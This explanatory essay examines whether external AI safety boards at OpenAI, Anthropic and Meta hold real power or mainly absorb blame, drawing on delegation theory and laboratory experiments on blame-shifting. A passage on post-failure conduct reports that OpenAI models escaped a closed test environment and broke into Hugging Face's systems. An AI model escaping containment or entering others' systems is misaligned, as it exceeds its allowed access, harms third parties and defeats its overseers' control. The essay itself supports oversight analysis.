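# External AI Safety Boards: Real Oversight or a Way to Shift Blame

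## What external safety boards are and how to tell power from appearance

An external safety board is a standing body, with members from outside a company's management, that advises on, reviews or decides safety matters. Several companies that build advanced AI systems have one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee and a separate council of experts on well-being. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to rule on disputed posts. That board was not created for AI, but it has a longer public record than the AI companies' own bodies. In October 2026, it made the case for outside scrutiny to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

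Such bodies are additions to the ordinary way of running a company. Shareholders elect a board of directors. As Anthropic explains in its account of the Trust, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage the employees. At each step, someone delegates all or part of a decision to someone else. Economists call the person or group that delegates the principal and the one that receives the decision the agent. A safety board complicates this chain because the company often acts as principal to the people who are supposed to judge it. It writes their charter and may also choose and pay them.

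### What a board can do

The weakest power an external board can have is to give advice that the company may ignore. A current example is the group of psychologists, doctors and other researchers in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), whose role is to advise the company and ask it questions.

Some outsiders can also review a company's work and publish what they find, but they cannot stop anything themselves. Their influence depends on how customers, reporters and lawmakers react. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI checking the company's tests for deceptive or manipulative model behaviour, and then to report publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

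A power to delay or veto goes further because it produces a binding decision, which the company has promised or is legally required to carry out. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement of the terms on which the state let OpenAI restructure.

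The last power is to appoint directors. Anthropic's Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This power is large but slow to use, because the share generally carries no vote on other matters. Trustees who dislike a planned launch must work through the directors, who can instruct or replace the chief executive.

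A board may have different powers over different kinds of decisions, so one has to assess its power over each kind separately. Meta, for example, treats its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts as binding but the board's policy recommendations as advice, to which the company promises to respond publicly within 30 days.

### Who counts as external

Boards described as "external" vary in their distance from the company. The closest type is a committee of company directors, who do not run the business from day to day but belong to the structure that governs it. OpenAI's committee sits in the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and its chair is not allowed to join the business's own board. However, the advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two of the foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

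Trustees are further removed from the company. Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in it. Their job is to choose directors, without becoming directors themselves. A separately incorporated board is its own legal entity and can employ its own staff. Meta's Oversight Board works this way. Its money passes through a trust, and Meta bars its employees, former employees and employees' spouses from membership.

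A hired auditor works for a separate organisation and comes in under a contract. An auditor on a short contract is not a standing body, so it falls outside the strict definition of an external safety board, but it belongs in the comparison because much of the newest outside review at AI companies takes this form. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations as assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and plans to have six of its staff work within OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

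People can easily mistake distance from a company for power over it. Transluce's staff are outsiders but can only report what they find, while the directors on OpenAI's committee are much closer to the company and can stop a release. The committee is to receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything left out of the public version.

### Two readings of the same body

One view, which may be called the commitment reading, is that a company sets up a safety board to limit its own future choices. Its managers know that a rival's launch or an investor's deadline may one day tempt them to release a system they would now judge unsafe, so they give part of the decision to people who don't face that temptation. Nossel (2026) draws on membership of Meta's Oversight Board to ask what good oversight of AI would require. The title, *Tying Tech to the Mast*, refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors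 bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without following them. He also told the sailors to ignore him when he begged to be untied, because otherwise the ropes would have been useless. Similarly, a board is a credible commitment only if the company has given up the easy ways to get around it.

A policy that a company writes and can rewrite alone does not meet this condition. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions contained a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards existed. The pledge virtually disappeared in February 2026, and Anthropic's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing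 ahead. Even if that judgment was reasonable, one can see why the board member wants someone outside the company to hold it to its commitments.

If a board serves to shift blame, the company keeps the decision and spreads the blame for it. Managers launch what they would have launched anyway, and if harm follows, they can point to the distinguished people who reviewed the plans. Political scientists call the wider practice blame avoidance, which means arranging decisions, organisations or messages so that less blame falls on oneself when things go wrong. Critics of AI companies more often speak of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible, or to fend off regulation, without changing conduct. The two charges overlap, but a company benefits from ethics washing while things are going well and from blame avoidance after a failure. A board could therefore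 do a lot for a company's image and still not protect it from blame.

A company's stated motives seldom show whether its board has real power. Meta says it created its board "because we don't think we should make those decisions alone." A company would say this whether it was giving up power or looking for someone to share the criticism.

### Power and blame are separate questions

Companies' motives for founding safety boards are mixed and mostly invisible. A company might found a board to protect its reputation and later find that it cannot bypass the board, or it might found one in good faith and then withhold information from it. A board's effects are easier to check, and the dispute about them divides into two questions. Can the board bring about a decision that the company does not want? And when something goes wrong, does blame move from the company to the board?

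The answers can combine in any of four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Blame stays with the company | Blame moves to the board |
|---|---|---|
| **The board can force an unwanted decision** | A board makes a company hold back a voice assistant for three months. When the assistant later leaks recordings, the press goes after the chief executive. | A board with a veto clears a tutoring app. Pupils come to harm, and lawmakers summon the board's chair to explain the approval. |
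| **The board cannot force an unwanted decision** | A council meets twice a year and the company files its notes unread. When a trading model fails, nobody outside mentions the council. | A company launches a medical chatbot against its council's private advice. Patients come to harm, the company says that experts had reviewed the product, and the public turns on the experts. |

The commitment reading requires a board with real power (the top row), whether or not blame moves (the column). Critics who favor the blame reading have the chatbot case in mind, where people without power are blamed for a choice they opposed. The tutoring app is harder to classify because it fits both readings, since the company gave up control and also escapes some criticism. It is doubtful that this is objectionable, because a board that could have refused but approved deserves part of the blame. Evidence that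 blame moves therefore does not prove that a board is a sham.

A board's weakness also does not prove that a company is using it to shift blame. OpenAI introduced its well-being council with the sentence "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Taken at its word, OpenAI was placing the council in the bottom left cell, where a board gives advice and the company keeps both the power and the blame. Such advice can still improve a product. A board can also add to a company's blame if the public learns that the company went ahead despite a clear warning.

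### What would tell the readings apart

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), an AI safety researcher joining OpenAI's committee, asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." For safety boards, the most direct behaviour of this kind is an overruled launch, which requires that management wanted to release a system, the board refused, and the company held the system back. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the testimony encouraging but adds that the public does not know when or why the committee made its requests. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts the committee's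 authority, or that it had doubts of its own and was content to wait.

Without that background, a delay is even weaker evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) traces the decision to worries among OpenAI's own researchers. Anyone who only counted postponed launches would credit a board with the employees' work. Counting vetoes could also lead someone to underestimate a board. One that never vetoes anything may be powerless, or managers may have learned not to bring it proposals that it would reject.

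How a company responds to a clash with its safety board is often more informative than the clash itself. The company may comply, or it may rewrite the board's charter, replace its members or close it down. Google closed an advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it. Much depends on who makes the final decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If that reading is right, the Trust has real power over Anthropic's board in ordinary times, but in a conflict with the founders, when that power would matter most, it would depend on the employees not joining them.

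Formal authority is the right to decide as written in a charter, contract or law, while real authority is actual influence over what happens. Control of money, members and information shows how far the first is likely to become the second. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Oversight Board, and it chose many of the first members, though the Just Security article notes that the board now recruits its own. Empty seats also matter. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that by October 2026 Anthropic's Trust had filled only three of its four places on a seven-seat board, and that the chief executive breaks ties. At OpenAI, the committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

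Information may be the hardest of these to judge from outside. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access does not compare with an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, approves the individual staff, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment for the work, keeps editorial control of the report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI turned down. This disclosure is important because it lets readers distinguish a clean result from a restricted search.

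The final test is what the company says after a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. That gives the committee the role of investigator, but doesn't mean it had approved the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures. The committee is partly to blame if it had heard about them and did nothing, but if it had not, any blame it receives will be for something it had no chance to prevent.

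Theories of delegation can explain why a company might want to give up power or shed blame. Experiments can show whether people blame a decision-maker less once someone else is involved, though only in simplified settings. Regulatory agencies and Meta's Oversight Board have years of documented clashes, but they differ from an AI company in important ways. The AI companies' own bodies provide the most direct evidence, but they are new and do much of their work in private.

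## Why organisations hand decisions to others: the theories

Scholars developed most theories of delegation by studying governments. Legislatures have handed decisions to agencies, commissions and central banks for more than a century, even though each transfer leaves elected politicians with less direct control. The oldest explanation is that specialists can write and adjust detailed rules better than politicians can. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) finds this incomplete, because politicians write very detailed tax laws when they want to and can hire expert advisers without giving them any power. Another explanation is that delegation saves effort, because legislators agree more easily on a general aim than on exactly who will pay for it.

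Both explanations apply to safety boards up to a point. A company may want a psychologist's opinion on a chatbot for teenagers, and its directors may lack the time to study every model. But it could meet either need by hiring people, so neither explains why it would create a standing body of outsiders and tell the public about it. Two other theories do explain this, one in which the company wants someone to share the blame and one in which it wants others to believe a promise.

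### Delegating to avoid blame

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) opens with Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others and keep the means of winning favours for themselves. It also quotes a modern firm that rents out temporary executives to troubled companies. According to the firm, the temporary executive makes the painful decisions and moves on, and the permanent leader then starts "untainted by any residual negative feelings toward his or her predecessor."

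Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, explained why politicians would care so much about avoiding blame. Voters have a negativity bias, meaning they react more strongly to real or threatened losses than to gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reform helps 600 voters and hurts 400 by the same amount. If one in ten of the winners switches their vote to the minister responsible, and one in four of the losers switches away, the minister gains 60 votes and loses 100, even though the reform did more good than harm. Weaver concluded that politicians work harder to escape blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones.

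Weaver's list of the resulting tactics includes keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck. It also includes surrendering discretion altogether, which politicians sometimes do even where keeping it would let them claim credit. This tactic complicates any test of safety boards, because it means that blame avoidance can lead someone to give up real power. A government might tie pensions to prices by law, for instance, so that no minister has to announce a disappointing increase. People find it hard to blame a minister for a decision that the minister could not have made.

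Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why the United States Congress sets up an agency to regulate an industry instead of writing a specific law and letting the courts enforce it. One of Fiorina's answers is that a general mandate separates the popular part of a policy from the unpopular part. For example, legislators can vote for clean air, which is popular, and leave the agency to decide which factory must install expensive filters. When the owner complains, legislators can blame the agency, and may even take the owner's side against it. They avoid both the work of deciding and much of the visible responsibility for the results.

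Fiorina recognised, however, that the vaguer the mandate, the less legislators know about what the agency will do with it, so cautious legislators should prefer to delegate narrowly. A company faces a similar choice when it writes a board's charter. A board with broad powers could absorb blame for many kinds of failure, but it could also make decisions the company did not expect.

Hood (2011), in *The Blame Game*, divides blame into two perceptions: that someone suffered an avoidable harm, and that a particular person or organisation was responsible for it. Officials can try to change either perception, and Hood sorts their methods by the tools they use. Presentational strategies rely on argument and publicity, such as offering an excuse, changing the subject or keeping quiet until attention moves elsewhere. Policy strategies change what an organisation does. Staff may follow a fixed protocol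 so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement, or stop offering a service that might go wrong. Agency strategies change who does the work, through delegation, partnerships and reorganisations that leave critics unsure who was in charge.

If a safety board is a way of avoiding blame, it belongs among Hood's agency strategies, but it can also support his other strategies. Managers can cite the board in a press statement or say they followed the review procedure. They can also use it to counter the perception that they were responsible, by arguing that the board was, or the perception that the harm was avoidable, by arguing that even independent experts had failed to foresee it.

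The board may not need any power to help a company avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher observe that companies can use management consultants to deflect anger over unpopular decisions, even though consultants only advise. In their laboratory experiment, when someone was handed a decision and chose unfairly, people mostly punished that person. Hill reports in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that those who delegate can escape blame even when the intermediary is powerless.

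### Delegating to make a promise believable

Majone thinks modern governments delegate mainly because they increasingly need other people to believe their promises. He accepts that legislators like to avoid blame, but a constant wish to escape blame cannot explain why European governments now often give power to independent agencies when they rarely did in the past.

Elected governments have trouble making lasting commitments because they hold power only for a time. A majority cannot bind the next one, and politicians gain little from policies that succeed only after the next election. Majone's clearest example is a public utility. A company that builds a water network cannot move the pipes elsewhere, so once it has built them, politicians can please voters by forcing prices below the long-run cost. Investors expect this and decline to build. If the government gives control of prices to a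 regulator that does not need votes, investors have less to fear and the network gets built. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians argue that they did so to stop cities from imposing rules so harsh that nobody would invest.

The same reasoning applies between countries. If several governments agree to fine polluters but each enforces the agreement itself, each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms. Handing enforcement to the European Commission makes the agreement more believable. Majone (2000) later warned that this benefit shrinks as the Commission becomes more political, and proposed delegating further, to independent European agencies.

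For this to work, the delegate must want something different from the person who delegates. The best-known version of this argument is Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government may sincerely want low inflation. But once workers and firms have agreed on wages, it can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers learn to anticipate this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. Rogoff's solution is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. But a banker who cared only about inflation would refuse to help when an unexpected shock put people out of work.

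Majone and Rogoff treat disagreement between principal and agent as the reason to delegate, although it is ordinarily a drawback. This also changes the delegate's duties. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, puts the fiduciary principle at the centre of such delegation. A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a child's inheritance, must serve a beneficiary's interests under the terms of the trust, even if the person who set it up would now prefer something else. A safety board built on this principle would answer to the people whom the company's systems might harm, and its members' job would include refusing requests from the company that appointed them.

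### Why creators keep control

A legislature can give an agency the right to decide and still influence most of what it does, because the legislature chooses the agency's leaders, sets its budget, writes its procedures and shapes what it learns. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) concentrates on procedures, which look neutral and attract little attention. Legislators find it hard to punish an agency after a bad decision, because they may not hear of it in time and must first agree that it was bad. Procedures let them influence decisions beforehand. If an agency must announce its plans, invite comments and justify its conclusions with evidence, the affected groups can alert legislators before the decision is final.

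Legislators can also use procedures to favour one side. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast compare medicines with industrial chemicals. American law required drug companies to prove that a new medicine was safe and effective before selling it. For chemicals, the government had to prove danger before restricting them. Both laws gave regulators power, but regulators could stop medicines far more easily than chemicals. A company can make the same choice when it writes a safety board's charter. It could write "no release until the company has shown the board that the system is safe" or "release in ten days unless the board shows that it is dangerous". Both give the board a veto, but the second would be nearly worthless to a part-time board without staff.

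Control through appointments is even harder to see, because a company that selects agreeable members will rarely need to overrule them, and an outsider who looks for clashes will find none. Funding also gives the company influence, because the board expects to need its money again next year. A company that controls what a board is told can make it ineffective even if its members are independent in every other way. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described such a problem at OpenAI as of October 2024. The company's directors could veto management's safety decisions, but they relied for information on an internal Safety Advisory Group. Company leadership appointed the group's members, who changed every year and had no protection from removal. If the group decided that a risk flagged by the testing team was not a real problem, it could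 recommend doing nothing. Caputo concluded that, to oppose the chief executive, the directors would need facts from people the chief executive controlled.

Procedures can also constrain the people who wrote them. Founders who make a charter hard to amend limit what they and their successors can do later, so it matters who can change the rules and how quickly.

### Why a veto without information achieves little

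*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how different people can hold the two kinds of authority. A principal and an agent must choose one project from several, or none. Neither knows at first which projects are good, but each can spend effort finding out. Their favourite projects may differ.

Their examples include a board of directors and its managers. A safety board with a veto fits the principal's role, since it has the final say, even if the company created it. The managers fit the agent's role because they investigate and propose projects.

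| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The board's benefit if its own favourite project goes ahead |
| b | The managers' benefit if their own favourite goes ahead |
| α | The fraction of B that the board can expect if the managers' favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
| β | The fraction of b that the managers can expect if the board's favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
| E | The probability that the board learns what each project is worth |
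| e | The probability that the managers learn this |
| g_P(E), g_A(e) | What the board and the managers spend, in time and effort, on finding out |

When the board has formal authority, the expected payoffs to the board (u_P) and to the managers (u_A) are:

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

With probability E the board knows the projects and picks its favourite, worth B. Otherwise, with probability e, the managers know the projects and propose their own favourite, from which the board can expect αB. The board approves it because αB is more than zero, which is what the board would get if it refused and no project went ahead. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and say that the managers then have real authority without formal authority.

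When the managers have formal authority, the payoffs become:

u_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

u_A = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Now managers who know the projects do as they like, and the board's opinion counts only when the board knows the projects and the managers do not. An advisory body is in the same position as this board, so it can have real influence only over matters that the company has failed to work out for itself.

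With effort held fixed, the board's payoff with a veto exceeds its payoff without one by E × e × (1 − α) × B. The veto matters only when both sides know the projects and want different ones, so it has no value if E is zero. For example, if B = 100, α = 0.6 and e = 0.9, and the cost of effort is left out, a board that knows nothing (E = 0) can expect 54 with or without a veto. A board that learns the facts half the time (E = 0.5) can expect 77 with a veto and 59 without.

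In the model, a board investigates less when it trusts the managers (a high α) and when it thinks they have studied the decision carefully (a high e). It also learns less about each decision when it is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

A veto can even reduce what managers tell a board. Suppose the managers have early information that would make the board's own investigation easier. If the board has the final say, being better informed makes it more likely to overrule them, so they share the information only if β is greater than e, meaning they expect to do reasonably well out of the board's favourite. If the managers keep the final say, they never lose by telling the board more. Managers may therefore tell an advisory council things they would hide from a board with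 a veto, unless the board has its own right to see documents and question staff.

The basic model assumes that the managers' favourite project always brings the board some benefit. This fits safety decisions badly, since safety boards exist because some projects may do serious harm. Suppose the board values a harmless release at 10 and a harmful one at −200. An uninformed board should then approve a release only if it puts the chance of harm below about 4.8 per cent, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal. It will still approve nearly everything if it gets its estimate from managers who sincerely think the risk is small.

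Aghion and Tirole's footnote on harmful projects is more useful to a safety board than much of their main model. If managers can prove that a project is not harmful, an uninformed board can withhold approval until they do. The board can do this without matching the managers' expertise, as long as the burden of proof lies with the managers and the board can check their evidence.

They also consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead but can stop the project later, at a cost. This principal steps in only when the expected loss exceeds that cost. By this reasoning, a board that can act only after a launch, once customers depend on the product, would tolerate problems it would have refused to accept beforehand.

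### What a company gains and loses: an illustration

An illustrative calculation combines the two theories. Let h be the chance that a product causes public harm, D the cost of the resulting blame in millions of dollars, and s the share of that blame that would move to the board. The company expects to gain h × s × D from having a board. Let p be the chance that the board blocks a decision the company wants, and V the value of that decision, also in millions of dollars. The company expects to lose p × V.

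With h = 0.1, s = 0.3 and D = 500, the gain is 15. With p = 0.2 and V = 100, the loss is 20, so the company would be better off without this board. The company breaks even at p = 0.15. If s stays the same whatever the board's powers, every further cut in p makes the board more attractive, and a company that cares only about blame would choose a board with p as close to zero as possible.

The company also benefits by an amount T from being trusted, but only if outsiders believe that p is above zero. Customers might buy more, for example, or lawmakers might hold back a harsher rule. T is 25 in the table.

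| Board | Blame moved | Trust gained | Decisions lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Powerless, and outsiders know it | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Powerless, but outsiders think it has power | 15 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Powerful, but outsiders do not believe it | 15 | 0 | 20 | −5 |
| Powerful, and outsiders believe it | 15 | 25 | 20 | 20 |

If outsiders can tell a powerful board from a powerless one, the powerful board is the better choice, with a net gain of 20 against 15. This holds whenever T is greater than p × V. If they can't, the company does best with a convincing imitation, because giving up real power earns it no extra trust. Honest companies therefore have a reason to let outsiders see their boards at work, and to offer evidence that a company with a powerless board could not produce. The calculation also suggests that a company will give away no more power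 than it needs to. If outsiders care only whether p is above zero, a board with p = 0.05 loses the company 5 and earns it the full 25 in trust, for a net gain of 35.

The example so far assumes that the board shifts blame without preventing any harm, which undervalues a good board. Suppose the powerful board also halves the chance of harm, from 0.1 to 0.05. The company's expected blame then falls from 50 with no board to 17.5, a saving of 32.5. After subtracting the 20 it loses in blocked decisions, the company gains 12.5. That is nearly as much as the 15 it gains from the powerless board, and a trust gain of just 3 would make the powerful board the better choice. Companies that take the danger seriously therefore need much less outside encouragement to accept a real check.

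### Where the theories predict different things

A company that mainly wants to avoid blame should hand over decisions that attract a lot of anger and are worth little to it, such as where to draw the line on offensive content when every answer will upset someone. To make a promise believable, it should hand over the decisions on which it expects to be tempted to break that promise, such as whether to release a profitable model while a rival is about to launch. A board that handles only minor questions fits blame avoidance, but it also fits ordinary good management, since Aghion and Tirole show that any sensible principal tends to delegate decisions that matter little to the principal and a lot to the agent. Giving away a decision worth a great deal to the company is harder to explain without the commitment theory.

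The theories also differ over whom the company should choose. A company seeking cover needs members whom the public knows and respects, preferably ones who are too busy or too friendly to interfere. A company that wants others to believe its promise should pick people known to be more cautious than its own managers and make them hard to remove. Moderate members can also serve this purpose. Rogoff's central banker is only somewhat stricter than society, and Aghion and Tirole describe owners who limit what they give up by delegating to a go-between whose aims lie between their own and their workers'.

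After a clash with the board, a company that values its commitment should comply and leave the board's powers alone, since firing the members would destroy the trust that the commitment had built. A company that wanted only protection from blame would look for ways around the board once the blocked decisions became worth more than that protection. It might narrow the board's remit or let members' terms lapse. Clashes are most informative when the company has a lot to lose by complying, because either kind of company might give way on small matters to keep up appearances. If harm follows a decision the board approved, the blame theory also predicts that managers will bring up the approval soon and repeatedly.

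The two theories make the same prediction when politicians avoid blame by actually giving up a decision, as Weaver says they sometimes do. The independent commission that chose which American military bases to close fits both theories, because members of Congress avoided responsibility for the closures and also limited their own control over them.

### Objections

The most basic objection to choosing between these theories comes from Fiorina, who surveyed the reasons why politicians delegate, described most of them as "mutually compatible" and declined to settle on one. Companies can also have several motives at once. A founder may support a safety board to restrain future managers, while the communications staff want the headlines and the lawyers want the paper trail.

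Others question whether blame works as Weaver supposed. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, notes recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, which should be the classic way to lose votes. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that political executives in a crisis do better by accepting responsibility than by deflecting it. If the public resents a company for hiding behind its experts, s in the calculation above is negative, and the board adds to the blame. The blame theory would then be a weaker guide to what works, but managers may still hand off decisions in the mistaken belief that doing so protects them. Hood doesn't regard all blame avoidance as bad, because when officials argue over who was at fault, they sometimes make it clearer who was responsible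 for what.

The commitment theory has a weakness. If a legislature cannot bind its successors to a policy, it cannot bind them to keep an agency either, since they can repeal the law that created it. The best reply is that repeal takes time, attracts attention and requires a majority, so an agency makes a promise harder to break even if it cannot guarantee it. This reply is weaker for companies. If the directors can rewrite a safety board's charter in a single private meeting, the board does almost nothing to make a promise harder to break.

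Majone's theory also depends on someone outside the company who will hold back until the promise is believable. Investors do this for water networks, but they are unlikely to do it for AI safety because many of them would profit from a faster release. The pressure would have to come from customers, employees, insurers or governments. Unless some of these treat a company with a strong board better than one with a weak board, T is zero, and the company's only selfish reason to accept a real check is that the board might prevent harm.

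## Experiments on whether delegating a decision shifts the blame

How much a safety board protects a company from blame depends on how people assign blame when someone else took part in a decision. Experimenters have measured this mainly with laboratory games and surveys. In the games, players who lose money through someone's choice can pay to punish whomever they like. In the surveys, people read about a failure and rate how much the person in charge is to blame.

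### A game with money and punishment

In Zurich, Bartling and Fischbacher had students play a game that several later teams copied. Each group had a dictator (economists' name for a player who divides money as they please), a possible delegate and two recipients. The dictator had 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The dictator could pick a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who could neither refuse it nor pass it on.

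Afterwards the computer picked one recipient at random, who could give up a point to take away up to seven points, divided among the other players in any way. The experimenters asked all recipients beforehand what they would do in every possible case, which showed how people would punish each choice, even if nobody in the group made it.

Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. Delegating therefore cut the dictator's punishment by about 69 per cent, far more than the 30 per cent assumed in the earlier illustration of what a company gains from a board. The two players' combined losses barely changed (5.02 points without delegation, 5.27 with it), so delegating moved the blame to the delegate without reducing the total.

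Dictators seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent of them delegated when nobody could punish and 56 per cent did when recipients could. Each figure comes from only about 35 dictators, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. People also delegate awkward choices outside such games. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and collaborators on business decisions, hotel bookings and meals. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice if it would affect someone else.

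Dictators who delegated lost control of the decision, and 60 per cent of delegates chose the fair split. Delegating still earned dictators the most after punishment, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Because punishment wiped out the profit from choosing unfairly themselves, dictators lost almost nothing if their delegate chose fairly. A company is in the same position only if the public would punish a harmful launch heavily enough to cancel the profit. If the launch would make billions whatever the reaction, a company that gives up the decision risks losing that money.

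### When the shift gets smaller

Bartling and Fischbacher also changed the game in three ways. The table shows the average points that players lost when the result was unfair.

| Version | Dictator, after choosing unfairly | Dictator, after delegating | Second player, after delegation | Dictators who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 | 56% |
| Delegation to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 | 39% |
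| No direct unfair choice | not possible | 1.53 | 2.85 | 78% |
| Ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 | 59% |

In the die version, dictators could leave the choice to a computerised die that everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split. The second player had no say. Dictators who used the die lost more than twice as many points as those who delegated to a person, but still far fewer than those who chose unfairly themselves. Recipients took fewer points in total, so some of the blame disappeared. A company that follows a fixed release procedure may get similar, partial protection, although a procedure, unlike a die, reflects somebody's judgement.

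When dictators could only choose fairly or delegate, delegating was their only way to get the larger payment. Recipients punished the delegate less in this case, but they did not clearly punish the dictator more for this apparent motive. The dictator's loss rose only from 1.31 to 1.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Over ten rounds with changing groups, recipients kept sparing dictators who delegated, and the dictators learned from it. The proportion who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. However, the session lasted little more than an hour, while the public has years to get to know a company.

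Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, found the same pattern of punishment online with American students. Their main experiment replaced punishment with rewards. Recipients rewarded dictators less when a delegate chose the fair split than when the dictators chose it themselves. A company that lets its board make popular decisions may therefore have to share the credit.

### A measure of responsibility

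To explain whom recipients punished, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility based on probability. A player is responsible for an unfair result to the extent that their move made it more likely. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance or to a player whose move made the unfair result less likely. If the result is fair, nobody is responsible.

Let u be the proportion of dictators who choose unfairly themselves, d the proportion who delegate, and q the proportion of delegates who choose unfairly. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair result is u + dq. Once the dictator has delegated, it is q, and once the delegate has chosen unfairly, it is 1. If delegating raised the probability, the two shares of responsibility are:

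Dictator's share = (q − u − dq) / (1 − u − dq)

Delegate's share = (1 − q) / (1 − u − dq)

In the main game, u was 0.17, d was 0.56 and q was 0.40, so the probability starts at 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.394. Delegating raises it by 0.006, to 0.40, and the delegate's choice raises it by another 0.6. The dictator's share is 0.006 / 0.606, or about 1 per cent, and the delegate's is about 99 per cent. Bartling and Fischbacher calculated the shares from other students' guesses about how people would play, and got 2 and 98 per cent.

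Recipients were less forgiving. After an unfair delegated choice, they took 5.27 points, 1.31 of them (about a quarter) from the dictator.

One likely reason is that recipients compared the dictator with someone who had chosen the fair split. The measure instead uses the average dictator, who was already quite likely to bring about an unfair result. Any dictator could have reduced the probability of that result to zero by choosing the fair split. Starting from zero, delegating raised the probability by 0.4 and the delegate's choice raised it by another 0.6, which would make the dictator 40 per cent responsible. The recipients' figure of a quarter lies between the two answers. Bartling and Fischbacher also point out that dictators who delegated had passed up a chance to guarantee a fair result.

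Some of the punishment may have had little to do with responsibility. When the dictator chose unfairly without delegating, the second player still lost 0.75 points, despite only having received 9 points. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, likewise found that people blame others for events they are not responsible for. If recipients took about 0.75 points from anyone who gained, only 0.56 of the 1.31 points they took from a dictator who delegated was for the act of delegating. Whether people punish profiting or delegating, a company that profits from a harmful product should expect to keep some of the blame, even if someone else approved it.

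Despite this gap, the measure predicted punishment better than the alternatives. It accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the points that recipients took away, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were and 21 per cent for one based only on whether the split was unfair.

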